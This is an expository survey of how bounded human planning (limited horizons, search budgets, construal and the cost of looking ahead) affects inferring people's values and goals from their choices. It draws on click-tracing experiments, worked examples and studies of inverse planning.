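The assumption that people choose construals well also affects what an observer infers. The soup shopper may have left the shop round the corner out of her construal. If she chose the construal well, the detour would gain her less than the effort of keeping the shop in mind, so an observer can still learn something from her purchases about how much she minds walking. The observer can't learn this if she left the shop out because she has never been down that street. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses value-guided construal to infer what a driver ignores.

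### Short horizon, low weight on the future, or noise

A person who neglects a distant consequence may not have looked that far ahead, may care little about the future, or may have made a random mistake. The first two can look alike because, in Huys and colleagues' model, a person who stops looking ahead with the same probability after every move gives later outcomes less weight on average, exactly as if she discounted the future.

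Experiments that change the distant consequence can separate these explanations. Suppose a cyclist chooses between a lane and a main road. The pleasant start of the lane is worth 3 units to her, but the steep hill on its fourth stretch is worth −4. The road is worth 0. If she looks three stretches ahead and counts everything later as zero, a logit rule with a beta of 1 gives the lane a probability of 95%. An observer who assumes that she plans the whole route will conclude that she does not mind hills. The table compares her with three other cyclists who value the lane and the hill as she does.

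| Cyclist | Hill costs 4, fourth stretch | Hill costs 40, fourth stretch | Hill costs 4, third stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks three stretches ahead | 95% | 95% | 27% |
| Sees the whole route, halves the weight of each later stretch | 92% | 12% | 88% |
| Stops looking with probability one half after each stretch | 87% | 83% | 78% |
| Sees the whole route, chooses noisily (beta of 0.2) | 45% | Under 0.1% | 45% |

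The cyclist with the short horizon ignores the hill however steep it becomes, then changes her mind abruptly when it moves within her horizon. The one who discounts the future still responds to the hill if it is steep enough. The one who stops planning at random differs from both because on most days she doesn't think as far ahead as the hill, so its steepness then makes no difference. Huys and colleagues' formula hides this difference by averaging over the points where a person might stop. Under a logit rule, noise alone can't make the cyclist choose the worse route more than half the time. An observer who doesn't know how much she minds the hill needs several such comparisons, because a careful planner with different tastes could also produce any single figure in the table.

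Delay can also help to distinguish a short planning horizon from impatience. Suppose that signing a form today brings a payment in ten years. Someone who discounts the future gives the payment little weight, while a patient person with a short planning horizon signs, because foreseeing the payment takes only one step of thought. Pointing out a distant consequence should also change the choice of someone who had not looked that far ahead, but have much less effect on someone who knew about it and did not care.

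### Choosing a model and checking the choice

The modeller should start from the mistakes people make in the task. Each model predicts that they will overlook something different.

| Model | What the person overlooks | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | Anything beyond the horizon | The distance of an important outcome |
| Pruning | Gains behind a large loss | The size of those gains |
| Best-first search | Good moves that look bad at first | How good the first step looks |
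| Value-guided construal | Details that barely affect the plan, even close ones | Whether a detail changes the best plan |

Models of construal and search can also be combined, since a construal determines which problem a person thinks about and the person must still search for a plan within it. Each added component needs enough data to support it, and a short record of final choices is seldom enough to fit both a construal and a detailed search.

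The clearest reason to doubt a fitted planning depth is when it changes with the evaluation function or the stopping rule. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than participants reported and more than some earlier studies found. The estimate fell when they changed the model to stop planning once its choice was unlikely to change. Choices alone were not enough to determine how readily people stop planning, and therefore exactly how far ahead they plan. Estimates for chess also vary. Eluchans and colleagues cite studies in which top players looked an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead, and another that estimated 13.8 for grandmasters.

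Comparisons of planning depth between people are more robust than estimates of the depth itself. Stronger players had greater fitted depths in all 22 versions of the four-in-a-row model that allow the comparison. But a value learner needs the actual depth, because it determines which consequences the person took into account.

A model can overestimate how far ahead a player looked if its evaluation function lacks a pattern she uses. An experienced player may recognise a winning formation at a glance, but a model without that pattern can find her move only by searching several moves ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues could mostly distinguish the effects of depth from those of the patterns in their model, but could not rule out confusion with patterns they had left out. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* addresses this problem by using differences between the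 predictions of the search model and a neural network to suggest what to add to the search model.

When two models differ in both search depth and evaluation function, a difference in fit could come from either. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model for people new to a game with an expert model, based on the four-in-a-row work, that searches deeper (about five moves) and uses a more sophisticated evaluation function. Fitting each depth with each evaluation function would help separate the two effects.

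Fitted noise that rises with the difficulty of the problem, as in the puzzles with the coloured dots, is another warning, because it suggests that the noise is standing in for something the modelled planner leaves out. Parameters can also compensate for each other exactly. In the four-in-a-row model, doubling the noise, the pruning threshold and all the pattern weights leaves every choice unchanged, so van Opheusden and colleagues fixed the size of the noise. If they had left it free, the data would have determined only the ratios between these parameters.

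A model that fits one kind of decision well should also predict another. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model to the moves of 40 people, then used it to predict which of two moves the same people would prefer in new positions. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers deliberately chose difficult positions, but the gap between the model's good fit and its modest predictions is a useful guide to how far to trust such a model in a new setting. Eye movements and other records of deliberation provide a further check.

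If several models pass these checks, a value learner should keep them all and weight each by how well it explains the behaviour. For the cyclist who keeps taking the lane, this leaves some probability that she does not mind hills and some that she never thought about the hill. An assistant could mention the hill and see whether she changes her route.

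## Finding out which planning strategy a person uses

If the cyclist planned her ride on an online map, a record of what she looked at would help show whether she had thought about the hill. If she opened the height profile and still took the lane, she knew the hill was there. Psychologists call this kind of recording process tracing.

### Why final choices fit several strategies

Suppose three people are looking for a flat. One reads every listing in full, one compares only the rents, and one takes the first flat under $1,000 a month. If the first flat on the list costs $900 and is both the best and the cheapest, all three will rent it. They would choose differently if the cheapest flat had no heating. An observer who wrongly assumed that the person comparing only rents had read every listing in full might then conclude that this person does not mind the cold.

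The problem gets worse when a decision has several steps. The puzzle in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) had only eight possible routes, but people could look up the payoffs along them in more than 2.7 billion different ways. The route a person takes is therefore weak evidence of how they found it. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* notes that with older methods, conflicting models sometimes fit the same data equally well.

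Early researchers asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, but these reports can be incomplete or inaccurate, as Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) point out in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*.

### Hiding the payoffs behind clicks

Mouselab, which Johnson, Payne and colleagues described in 1989, lets researchers see how people search for information. A table on a computer screen lists the options and their features, with a box covering each entry, and the participant clicks on a box to see what is behind it. In a choice between flats, someone who opens all the rents first is probably comparing the flats on rent, while someone who opens everything about one flat before moving to the next is probably judging each flat as a whole.

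The planning version is called Mouselab-MDP, after the Markov decision process. The participant steers a cartoon spider through a web, where each point holds a hidden gain or loss. She can click on a point to reveal its payoff. Each click costs one game dollar in Jain and colleagues' version and requires a three-second wait in Callaway and colleagues' version. When she has seen enough, she moves the spider with the arrow keys and collects only the payoffs on its path. Each click represents one step of planning, in which she imagines a future situation and judges how good it would be.

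### When looking is worth the price

Before choosing a route, the participant has to choose what to look at and when to stop. Computer scientists call this the metalevel decision problem. It is a Markov decision process whose actions are steps of thinking, the same kind that Lieder and colleagues used to find shortcuts for choosing among gambles. The person's belief state is everything she knows so far. In the standard notation, which *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) sets out, T(b, c, b′) is the probability that computation c, such as revealing one payoff, changes the belief state from b to b′. Each computation carries a penalty. Stopping is also an action, and its value is the expected payoff of the route that looks best at that point.

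The value of making computation c and then continuing as well as possible is

Q(b, c) = −price + Σ_b′ T(b, c, b′) × max_c′ Q(b′, c′)

A computation is worth making if making it has a higher expected value than stopping now. The value of the computation is the difference between these two expected values. If the person will stop right after the computation, its value equals the expected improvement in her final choice minus the penalty for computing.

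Suppose a walker can take a ridge path, which she knows is worth 2, or a valley path, which is worth 10 if the bridge is open and −10 if it is closed. Both are equally likely, so the valley is worth 0 on average, and she takes the ridge if she doesn't check the bridge. If she checks first, half the time she finds the bridge open and gets 10, and half the time she finds it closed and takes the ridge for 2, so she gets 6 on average. Checking raises her average payoff by 4, so she should check if doing so deducts less than 4 from her payoff and take the ridge without checking if it deducts more.

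Checking the bridge is worth less when one route already looks clearly better. If the ridge is worth 6, checking improves her choice by only 2. If the ridge is worth 10 or more, she would take it whatever she found, so checking is pointless even if it is free. If the valley could be worth 20 or −20 and the ridge 2, checking would be worth up to 9. Someone who plans well should therefore look more when looking is cheap and when payoffs vary widely. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes an experiment designed to show that people gradually learn to do this. The experiment combines two click prices with two spreads of rewards.

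With several hidden payoffs, the walker also has to consider what she might look at next. Suppose the ridge is worth 6 and the valley has two stretches, each worth 5 or −5 with equal probability. After one look, the valley's expected value is at most 5, still less than the ridge's 6. A myopic planner, who treats every look as her last, will therefore never look. But if the first stretch turns out to be worth 5, a second look has an even chance of revealing that the valley is worth 10, which is 4 more than the ridge, so it improves her choice by 2 on average. The value of starting to look is −price + ½ × (2 − price), which is positive if the price of each look is below about 0.67.

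This calculation soon becomes enormous. The web in Callaway and colleagues' first experiment has 16 hidden payoffs and more than four billion possible belief states. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) notes that finding the best way to plan is exponentially harder than solving the route problem itself. Callaway and colleagues computed the best strategy, then tested whether people planned that way.

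### How close people come to the best strategy

In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds. Every point held −10, −5, 5 or 10 with equal probability, and people could click only on points next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. Callaway and colleagues compared their clicks with the optimal strategy, a myopic planner, random clicking and 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model went through all the nearby points first, followed one route to its end first, or always continued along the route that looked best so far (best-first search). The models paired each of these three orders with every combination of four limits on the search: stopping at a good enough route, stopping when one route was far enough ahead, pruning bad routes and limiting depth.

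People planned efficiently. They earned 0.92 points per round less than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They clicked on a route that currently looked best 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal strategy fitted 45 people best, a version of best-first search fitted 41, and other models fitted 9. But best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, so the experiment could not show whether people had adapted to the web or always plan this way.

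The second experiment, with 298 people, used three versions of the web that differed in where the large payoffs were. When only the first point on each route could hold a large gain or loss, the best strategy was to check all the first points. When only the last point could, it was to follow each route to its end. When every point could, it was to pursue the most promising route. In each version, the best strategy also predicted people's clicks best among these three. When the large payoffs were at the end, people kept clicking until they reached them, ignoring small losses along the way.

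The third experiment, with 291 people, let participants click anywhere. When the largest payoffs were at the end, most people looked there first and planned backwards. When payoffs were equally spread, they preferred to plan forwards. In 92.4% of clicks they chose a point whose predecessor they had already seen, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. This preference reduced their earnings only slightly. Callaway and colleagues suggest that working out where an action leads may be easier than working out which actions lead to a given place.

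In the last experiment, 93 people planned road trips and typed city names to see hotel prices. They skipped ahead on 7.2% of searches, and were more likely to do so when it was more useful. Across the four experiments, the optimal strategy predicted people's clicks better than every heuristic model in seven of the eight environments. This may be because it had a subtler rule for when to stop, based on the full range of possible payoffs. When Callaway and colleagues gave the heuristic models a similar rule, they fitted much better, but the optimal strategy still fitted best in six of the eight environments.

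These results support resource rationality, but they provide little evidence about whether people look at enough information. Callaway and colleagues estimated a separate click price for each person, so someone who looked too little would seem to have a high price. The experiments therefore mainly test whether people look at the right things. When deciding whether to stop, people also responded too weakly to how far the best route was ahead of the next best. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* cites earlier work in which even long practice did not bring people close to the best strategy when all payoffs varied equally.

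The myopic planner predicted people's clicks poorly and earned less than the optimal strategy. It is still unclear how people find such good strategies. They may learn them from experience, but Callaway and colleagues don't know how they could learn so quickly.

### Identifying a person's strategy from clicks

Jain and colleagues developed a method that infers which strategy a person used in each round. They went through the click sequences from an experiment with 31 rounds and added a new strategy to their list whenever none on it could explain a sequence. They ended up with 79 strategies of 13 types. Some involve looking only at immediate payoffs, some involve looking at the final payoffs first and stopping after finding a large one, and one involves no looking at all. They classified sequences without a visible pattern as random clicking.

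People seldom follow a strategy perfectly, so the method gives each strategy a probability for every possible click:

P(c | b, strategy) ∝ exp[(1/τ) × Σ_k w_k f_k(c, b)]

The 51 features f_k describe the click, for example how many steps ahead the clicked location is or whether it lies on a route with a known loss. The weights w_k set how strongly the strategy favours each feature, and τ sets how closely people follow the strategy. This is the logit rule applied to clicks instead of final choices. The probability of the whole sequence under that strategy is the product of the probabilities of all the clicks in a round, including the decision to stop.

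One round may contain few clicks, so the method also uses the rounds before and after it. It assumes that a person uses one strategy per round and then either keeps it, with a fixed probability, or jumps to any of the other 78 with equal probability. Jain and colleagues also tried a version in which people move gradually between similar strategies, but the version with jumps fitted better. A standard algorithm finds the most likely sequence of strategies for the whole session. If the probability of keeping a strategy is 0.5, the method infers that someone switched for a single round and then switched back only if the clicks in that round are more than 6,000 times as likely under the new strategy as under the original one.

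To check the method, Jain and colleagues simulated 2,500 people who played 31 rounds each and learned in different ways. The method identified the correct strategy in 80% of rounds and the correct type of strategy in 92%. Because the simulated people used only strategies on the list, this test shows that the method can tell those strategies apart, but not that real people use them. The evidence that real people use them is that each of their clicks was on average three to six times as likely under the best-fitting strategy as under random clicking.

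Researchers used the method to study how people improve with practice. In a web where the largest payoffs are at the end, people who received no feedback often began by looking at very little or only at immediate payoffs, and many later switched to checking the final payoffs first. In an experiment with 164 people, those who received feedback on their clicks used the best strategy in 58% of rounds, compared with 31% for those who received no feedback and 24% for those who received feedback on the spider's moves. Most of the sequences of strategies people used (86%) were unique.

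People's strategies also depended on where the large payoffs were in the web. After practice, when the large payoffs were at the end, the most common strategy was to search for the best final payoff, which people did in 45% of rounds. They almost never used this strategy when the large payoffs were at the start or evenly spread. With evenly spread payoffs, the most common strategy scored only 0.81 on a scale from 0 for the worst strategy on the list to 1 for the best. People used the best strategy in 5.5% of rounds. A person's strategy in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of their strategy in a very different one.

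### Measuring how costly a person finds looking ahead

To help explain why people plan as they do, and not only how, Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the Costs of Planning*, inferred how costly each person finds planning. They linked a high cost of considering future outcomes both to short-sighted choices and to acting without planning. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, extended this work with Lieder. The method assumes that each person has five cost weights and chooses clicks by a logit rule based on the value of each computation. It uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from the clicks. Because the payoffs are known, the cost of thinking is the only unknown part of the reward function.

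Felso simulated 122 people with known weights and correlated these with the weights that the method recovered.

| Cost weight | What it penalises | Correlation with true weight |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | Each further step ahead that a click looks | 0.77 |
| Effort | Every click | 0.54 |
| Distance | Moving the mouse further | 0.88 |
| Non-forward search | Looking at a point before the one that leads to it | 0.69 |
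| Non-backward search | Looking at a point before any that follow it | 0.71 |

An experiment with 335 people tested whether the method could recover costs that Felso had imposed. People had to wait after each click, and the wait was longer for payoffs further ahead. One group waited 7 seconds after revealing a payoff one step away, 12 seconds for two steps and 17 seconds for three. The method classified a person's added depth cost as high or low with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy for the added effort cost was only 51%, possibly because larger effort costs did not reduce the number of clicks as intended.

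An accuracy of 70% is enough to compare groups but not to build an assistant around one person's planning depth. The weights are hard to separate. In this web, the payoffs furthest ahead are also furthest from the centre of the screen, so a person who dislikes moving the mouse looks much like one who dislikes thinking ahead. When everyone had to have the same model, the one with all five weights fitted the data best. When Felso let the model vary between people, the one with only mouse distance fitted the most people, about 19%, and the full model fitted almost none. The method also relies on the myopic value of each click, which predicted people's behaviour poorly in Callaway and colleagues' experiments.

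In a further study of 710 people, the weights did not predict how much people said they plan in everyday life, beyond what age, gender and IQ predicted. Older people seemed to have a slightly higher depth cost, but this relationship disappeared when Felso left out 41 people who only clicked outwards from the start. Some of them may have thought that the rules required this, so a misunderstanding of the task can look like a dislike of thinking ahead.

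### How click records can mislead

Having to click may change how people plan. Jain and colleagues cite a 1996 comparison by Lohse and Johnson, in which people using Mouselab gathered less information, and in a somewhat different order, than people whose eye movements were recorded. An observer could mistake this effect for a habit of planning little. The planning version of Mouselab also makes some things easier, because revealed payoffs stay on the screen and people don't have to remember them, so someone who plans well in the task may plan much worse in their head.

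Jain and colleagues reply that an experiment can still show how a change in the task affects planning, as long as the effect would go in the same direction if looking were easier. They also suggest that a click may resemble everyday planning more than a glance does, because people usually have to imagine the consequences of an action and cannot read them off a screen. Nobody has compared the plans people make in the two situations closely enough to settle this.

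With eye tracking, people can inspect information with almost no effort, since a glance takes a fraction of a second. In the four-in-a-row game, van Opheusden and colleagues used eye tracking to check their search model while the whole board was visible. Jain and colleagues propose showing all the payoffs and inferring strategies from eye movements in the same way as from clicks. But a glance is weaker evidence than a paid click, because people also look at things they aren't thinking about and can think about a consequence without looking at it.

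The method is also limited by its list of strategies, which Jain and colleagues built by hand from a single task. Their program works only for symmetrical webs without loops. If a person's real strategy is missing from the list, the method will pick the nearest one or treat her clicks as random. A low probability for her clicks even under the best-fitting strategy may mean this has happened. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* addresses the problem by having a computer find strategies in the click data.

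Laboratory tasks may also differ from everyday planning because a participant knows that a click costs a dollar, while someone choosing a pension does not know how long it will take her to understand the options or how much that will improve her choice. Eluchans and colleagues complain that most planning studies use problems small enough for people to search completely. Their own dot puzzles are larger, but the paths people traced do not show which other paths they considered.

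Recent work addresses some of these limitations. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) applies the theory outside the laboratory, to a game that people play for their own reasons. Thinking time is a cruder record than clicks because it shows how long a player thought but not what she thought about. However, recording it does not interfere with her planning. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about choosing test environments that reveal as much as possible about a person's cognitive limits. For Felso's method, that could mean using a web in which payoffs more steps ahead are no farther away on the screen.

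### How a value learner can use these records

People leave similar records of their planning outside the laboratory. Felso compares the spider task to using someone's browsing history to work out how they planned a trip. Such a record shows which consequences a person knew about when they chose, and a value learner can use it even without identifying their exact strategy.

Suppose a flat-hunter is choosing between two flats that differ only in rent and noise. One is certainly quiet. The other is $100 a month cheaper but has an even chance of being noisy, and its listing gives the noise level on a separate tab. She takes the cheaper flat, which turns out to be noisy. If she opened the tab first, she minds the noise by less than $100 a month. If she didn't open it, an observer needs a model of why to infer how much she minds noise. If she knew about the tab, would have found opening it as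 bad as losing $5 a month, and plans well, she minds noise by at most $110 a month, since otherwise she would have checked. If she knew the flat might be noisy but didn't notice the tab, the limit is $200 a month. If she never thought about noise, her choice sets no limit.

Her behaviour with other listings can help the learner weigh these explanations. If she usually opens the tab, she probably knew it was there this time. The learner also needs to estimate how much she minds opening it, because the limit is looser if she minds more. In the spider task, researchers know what each payoff is worth and can estimate people's reluctance to look from their clicks. With the flat-hunter, both her reluctance to look and the value she places on quiet are unknown, and separating them takes further evidence.

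## Inferring goals by inverting a bounded planner

An observer usually sees only a person's actions, not what she looked at before choosing or how far she planned. But the observer can treat the limit on her planning as unknown, like her reward function, and infer both from the same actions.

### The procedure

The observer first chooses a planner, for example one that looks k moves ahead, and a rule for turning its results into choices, usually the logit rule. The observer then lists the reward functions the person might have and the values k might take, and gives each a prior. After that, the observer runs the planner for every combination of reward function and limit. Each run gives the probability of the actions the person took, and multiplying these probabilities gives the combination's score. Finally, for each reward function, the observer averages the scores over all the limits, weighting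 each limit by its prior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Σ_k P(k) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t; R, k)

R is a candidate reward function, D is the observed behaviour, and π(a_t | s_t; R, k) is the probability that a planner with reward function R and limit k takes action a_t in situation s_t. The formula is Bayes' rule with a likelihood that allows for an unknown limit. Summing over reward functions instead of limits gives the posterior for the person's limit.

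### A maze with two exits

Suppose a woman in a maze can leave by a near exit, two moves away, or a far exit, five moves away. Either the near exit is worth 6 to her and the far one 10, or the reverse, and an observer thinks both cases equally likely. Moves carry no penalty, and she chooses by the logit rule with a beta of 1. She either sees the whole maze or looks only three moves ahead and counts any exit beyond that as 0. The table gives the probability that she takes the near exit.

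| Her preference | Sees the whole maze | Looks three moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Far exit (near 6, far 10) | 1.8% | 99.8% |
| Near exit (near 10, far 6) | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |

She takes the near exit. An observer who assumes that she sees the whole maze gives this choice a probability of 98.2% if she prefers the near exit and 1.8% if she prefers the far one, and so is 98% sure that she prefers the near exit. An observer who considers the two horizons equally likely averages each row, which gives 99.1% and 50.8%, and is only 66% sure.

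Later she starts from a spot where both exits are within three moves, and she takes the far one. Her horizon makes no difference here, so this choice has a probability of 98.2% if she prefers the far exit and 1.8% if she does not. The second observer is now 97% sure that she prefers the far exit and equally sure that she looks only three moves ahead. For the first observer, the evidence from the two choices cancels out, leaving even odds on which exit she prefers. An assistant with the second observer's beliefs would know to tell her about the far exit when it is more than three moves away.

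These figures depend on assumptions the observer must make. If the observer had given the short horizon a prior of 10% instead of 50%, they would have put 89% on the near exit after the first choice, compared with 53% for a prior of 90%. After the second choice, these two observers would disagree less, putting 87% and 98% respectively on the far exit. The value she gives to an unseen exit also matters. If she assumes it is worth 8, the average of the two rewards, a short horizon no longer makes her almost certain to choose the near exit, and the observer puts 93% on the near exit after her first choice.

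The observer also has to decide whether her horizon is a fixed trait or varies between occasions. Suppose she starts from the original spot ten times and takes the near exit every time. An observer who assumes a fixed horizon is still only 65% sure that she prefers the near exit, because someone who never sees the far exit would always take the near one. An observer who assumes she is equally likely to have either horizon each time is 99.9% sure, because she would have seen the far exit on about half the occasions and would probably have taken it if she preferred it.

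### Inferring goals from unfinished and failed plans

An assistant is most useful if it can work out what someone wants before she finishes, even if her plan is going wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that updates its inference about a player's goal after every move. One test puzzle is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. A short-sighted player may use her only key on the first door on the way to a gem, then find a second locked door behind it that she can't open.

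The modelled player plans in stages. She first draws a search budget, the number of situations she will examine before acting, from a distribution that makes very short and very long searches unlikely. With the usual settings, the budget averages 38. She tends to examine the most promising situations first, judging them by the number of moves needed to reach them plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance. In the gem puzzle this estimate ignores walls and doors, so she may walk towards a gem she can't reach. When her budget runs out, she follows the plan to the last situation she examined, then plans again from there.

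The observer's program keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each made up of a goal and a plan for reaching it. After every move, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. A goal's probability is the total weight of the guesses that include it. If the player walks past the door that leads to the red gem, the program gives less weight to the guesses with the red gem as the goal.

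Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on simulated players in four tasks with 3 to 20 possible goals. Some players moved optimally, and the others used the bounded planner just described. The researchers compared the method with two versions of standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the logit rule and works out the best action in every situation for each possible goal. One version sampled up to 250,000 situations at random. The other was given each player's path in advance and concentrated its calculations there, which no observer could do in practice. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the moves, with the average computing time per move in brackets.

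| Task | Bounded planner | Logit | Logit, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Gems, doors and keys (3 goals) | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

The ordinary logit method did no better than guessing in two tasks, mainly because it could not finish its calculations. When the researchers removed this problem by revealing the path, it ranked the true goal first more often than the bounded planner did in all four tasks. The bounded planner's main advantage here was therefore needing far less computation in large problems. It also did better early in the gem puzzle, where it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time after a quarter of the moves, compared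 with 44% for the logit method that knew the path.

The method also worked fairly well on real people. Five volunteers produced 30 paths each, and the program ranked their true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in the spelling task. With simulated players in the gem puzzle, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when the players gave up searching much sooner than the program assumed, and rose to 90% when they estimated distance better than it assumed. Players who plan badly also behave more randomly, so their goals are harder to infer with any model.

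### Comparing the inferences with human judgements

People are good at guessing what someone was trying to do when a plan fails. In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths through the gem maze and asked them to guess the goal as each path unfolded. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the bounded planner's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the logit method that knew the path in advance.

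*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a larger study by some of the same researchers, added two other kinds of mistake to the planner. A player may do something she did not intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. She may also temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". The researchers designed 16 sequences of moves for each of two tasks, the gem maze and the block-spelling task, including optimal play and different kinds of mistake. They analysed the guesses of 18 people in the gem maze and 27 in the block-spelling task.

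The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average guesses in the gem maze and 0.86 in the spelling task. Both were higher than the correlations for the logit model and for versions of the model that each left out one kind of mistake. In one sequence, the player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and locks herself out. People immediately inferred that she wanted the red gem, and so did the bounded model. The logit model's probability for the red gem fell, and it favoured the yellow one, because that was now the only gem she could reach without a key. In the spelling task, a player built "paer", and the logit model gave "reap" a higher probability than "pear" because "reap" would take fewer moves to build from there.

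The simpler models did as well or better on some sequences. In the gem maze, when the only mistakes were a few false steps, models that explained mistakes only as random actions fitted people's guesses slightly better than the full model. In the spelling task, the logit model fitted well even on sequences with short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the player had to undo only one or two actions, which is easy to explain as noise. Modeling people as bounded planners should therefore help an observer most when their mistakes take a long time to correct or cannot be undone.

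Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the guesses they were trying to explain. The full model stayed ahead under most settings they tried, but new sequences would have provided a stronger test. The correlations also measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about what a player wants. The first study's ranking of true goals is better evidence for value learning, because a value learner needs to know the player's actual goal.

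### Inferring how long a person plans

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, learn the distribution of search budgets from behaviour, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it in advance. The inference budget is how long a person's planning procedure runs before it stops, and they assume that the person draws a new budget for each decision. They estimate a separate distribution of budgets for each person or group, along with a reward function that everyone shares. A person who always looks three moves ahead would have a distribution concentrated on three.

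Their opening example resembles the maze with two exits. An agent chooses the better of two goals when it is easy to find, but chooses the worse one when finding the better goal takes a harder search, even though the path to the better goal is equally long in both cases. A logit rule based on the true values of the options can't explain the switch, because those values have not changed.

If an observer wants to allow for any budget from 1 to 20 steps of thought, running the planner separately for each budget would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still give a usable answer, and which build each answer from the previous one. For example, a planner that looks 20 moves ahead first looks 1 move ahead, then 2, and so on. The observer saves the choice probabilities after each step and so gets all 20 answers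 from a single run of 20 steps.

Jacob and colleagues tried this in three settings. The first was a maze with five exits, in which five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a logit model and 16% for a planner that always looked 20 moves ahead. Their model also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, whereas the logit model did not clearly distinguish between them. The test favoured their model, because the simulated agents planned exactly as it assumed. Jacob and colleagues think the remaining errors came from inaccurate estimates of the rewards, so estimating a person's limits accurately does not guarantee accurate estimates of her values.

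The second setting was a language game with human players. The speaker sees three colour patches and describes one of them so that the listener can pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if one of the other patches is an even clearer purple. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. The data covered 948 games with about 47,000 rounds. When Jacob and colleagues estimated a separate distribution for each level of player skill, the budget model identified the speaker's patch 84.0% of the time and the logit model 83.9%. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, the budget model scored 82.7%, below both the logit model (83.5%) and a model that took the words literally (83.3%). The inferred budgets were still informative, because the model treated the weakest players as entirely literal speakers and the stronger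 ones as a mixture.

The third setting was chess, where the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The researchers compared the budget model with a stronger rival than the logit rule. This rival also searched, but instead of a budget it fitted how strongly the search favoured moves that a neural network trained on human games rated as likely. With players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves and the rival 43.77%, a difference of about 48 moves out of 12,040. The gain was similar when games were grouped by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed, but these results are not independent confirmation because they used the same test moves. The fitted budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as they should if they measure how much people think. Chess tests only the inference of limits, because the observer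 already knows that the players want to win.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning horizon depend on the situation. They inferred a shared reward function and a changing horizon from 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road. Their system predicted 64.7% of actions in new episodes, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A network trained only to copy the actions, without inferring any reward, predicted 68.9%. The reward functions inferred by the new system and the standard method had a correlation of about 0.75, slightly below the 0.80 between two training runs of the new system. The better predictions therefore did not require a very different account of what people wanted. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so other tests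 are needed to show that a bounded planner recovers them better.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

The systems described so far assume that a person's search is limited. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* instead uses value-guided construal, in which a person plans over a simplified picture of the problem. It also models how habit affects what a driver notices. For example, someone who learned to drive where roads rarely freeze may overlook ice. A weight λ for each kind of object measures this bias. Considering any object reduces reward by one unit, so a driver with a weight of −10 for ice considers an ice patch only if doing so is worth about 11 units to her.

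The researchers analysed only simulated driving and assumed that they knew the reward function. In a small grid world, drivers earned 100 units for reaching their goal and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice could make them slip sideways. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50, and tried to recover each driver's weights from 125 trips. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well but had difficulty with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver watches for parked cars, whatever her bias, so her trips provide little evidence of that bias.

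The researchers then tested whether a standard method could explain a driver's inattention to ice as a preference for it. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave the method the correct rewards for everything except ice. The method could then fit a reward for driving on ice, along with the driver's randomness and discounting. The driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the best-fitting standard model crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. No setting of these parameters could explain the driver's inattention as a preference for ice.

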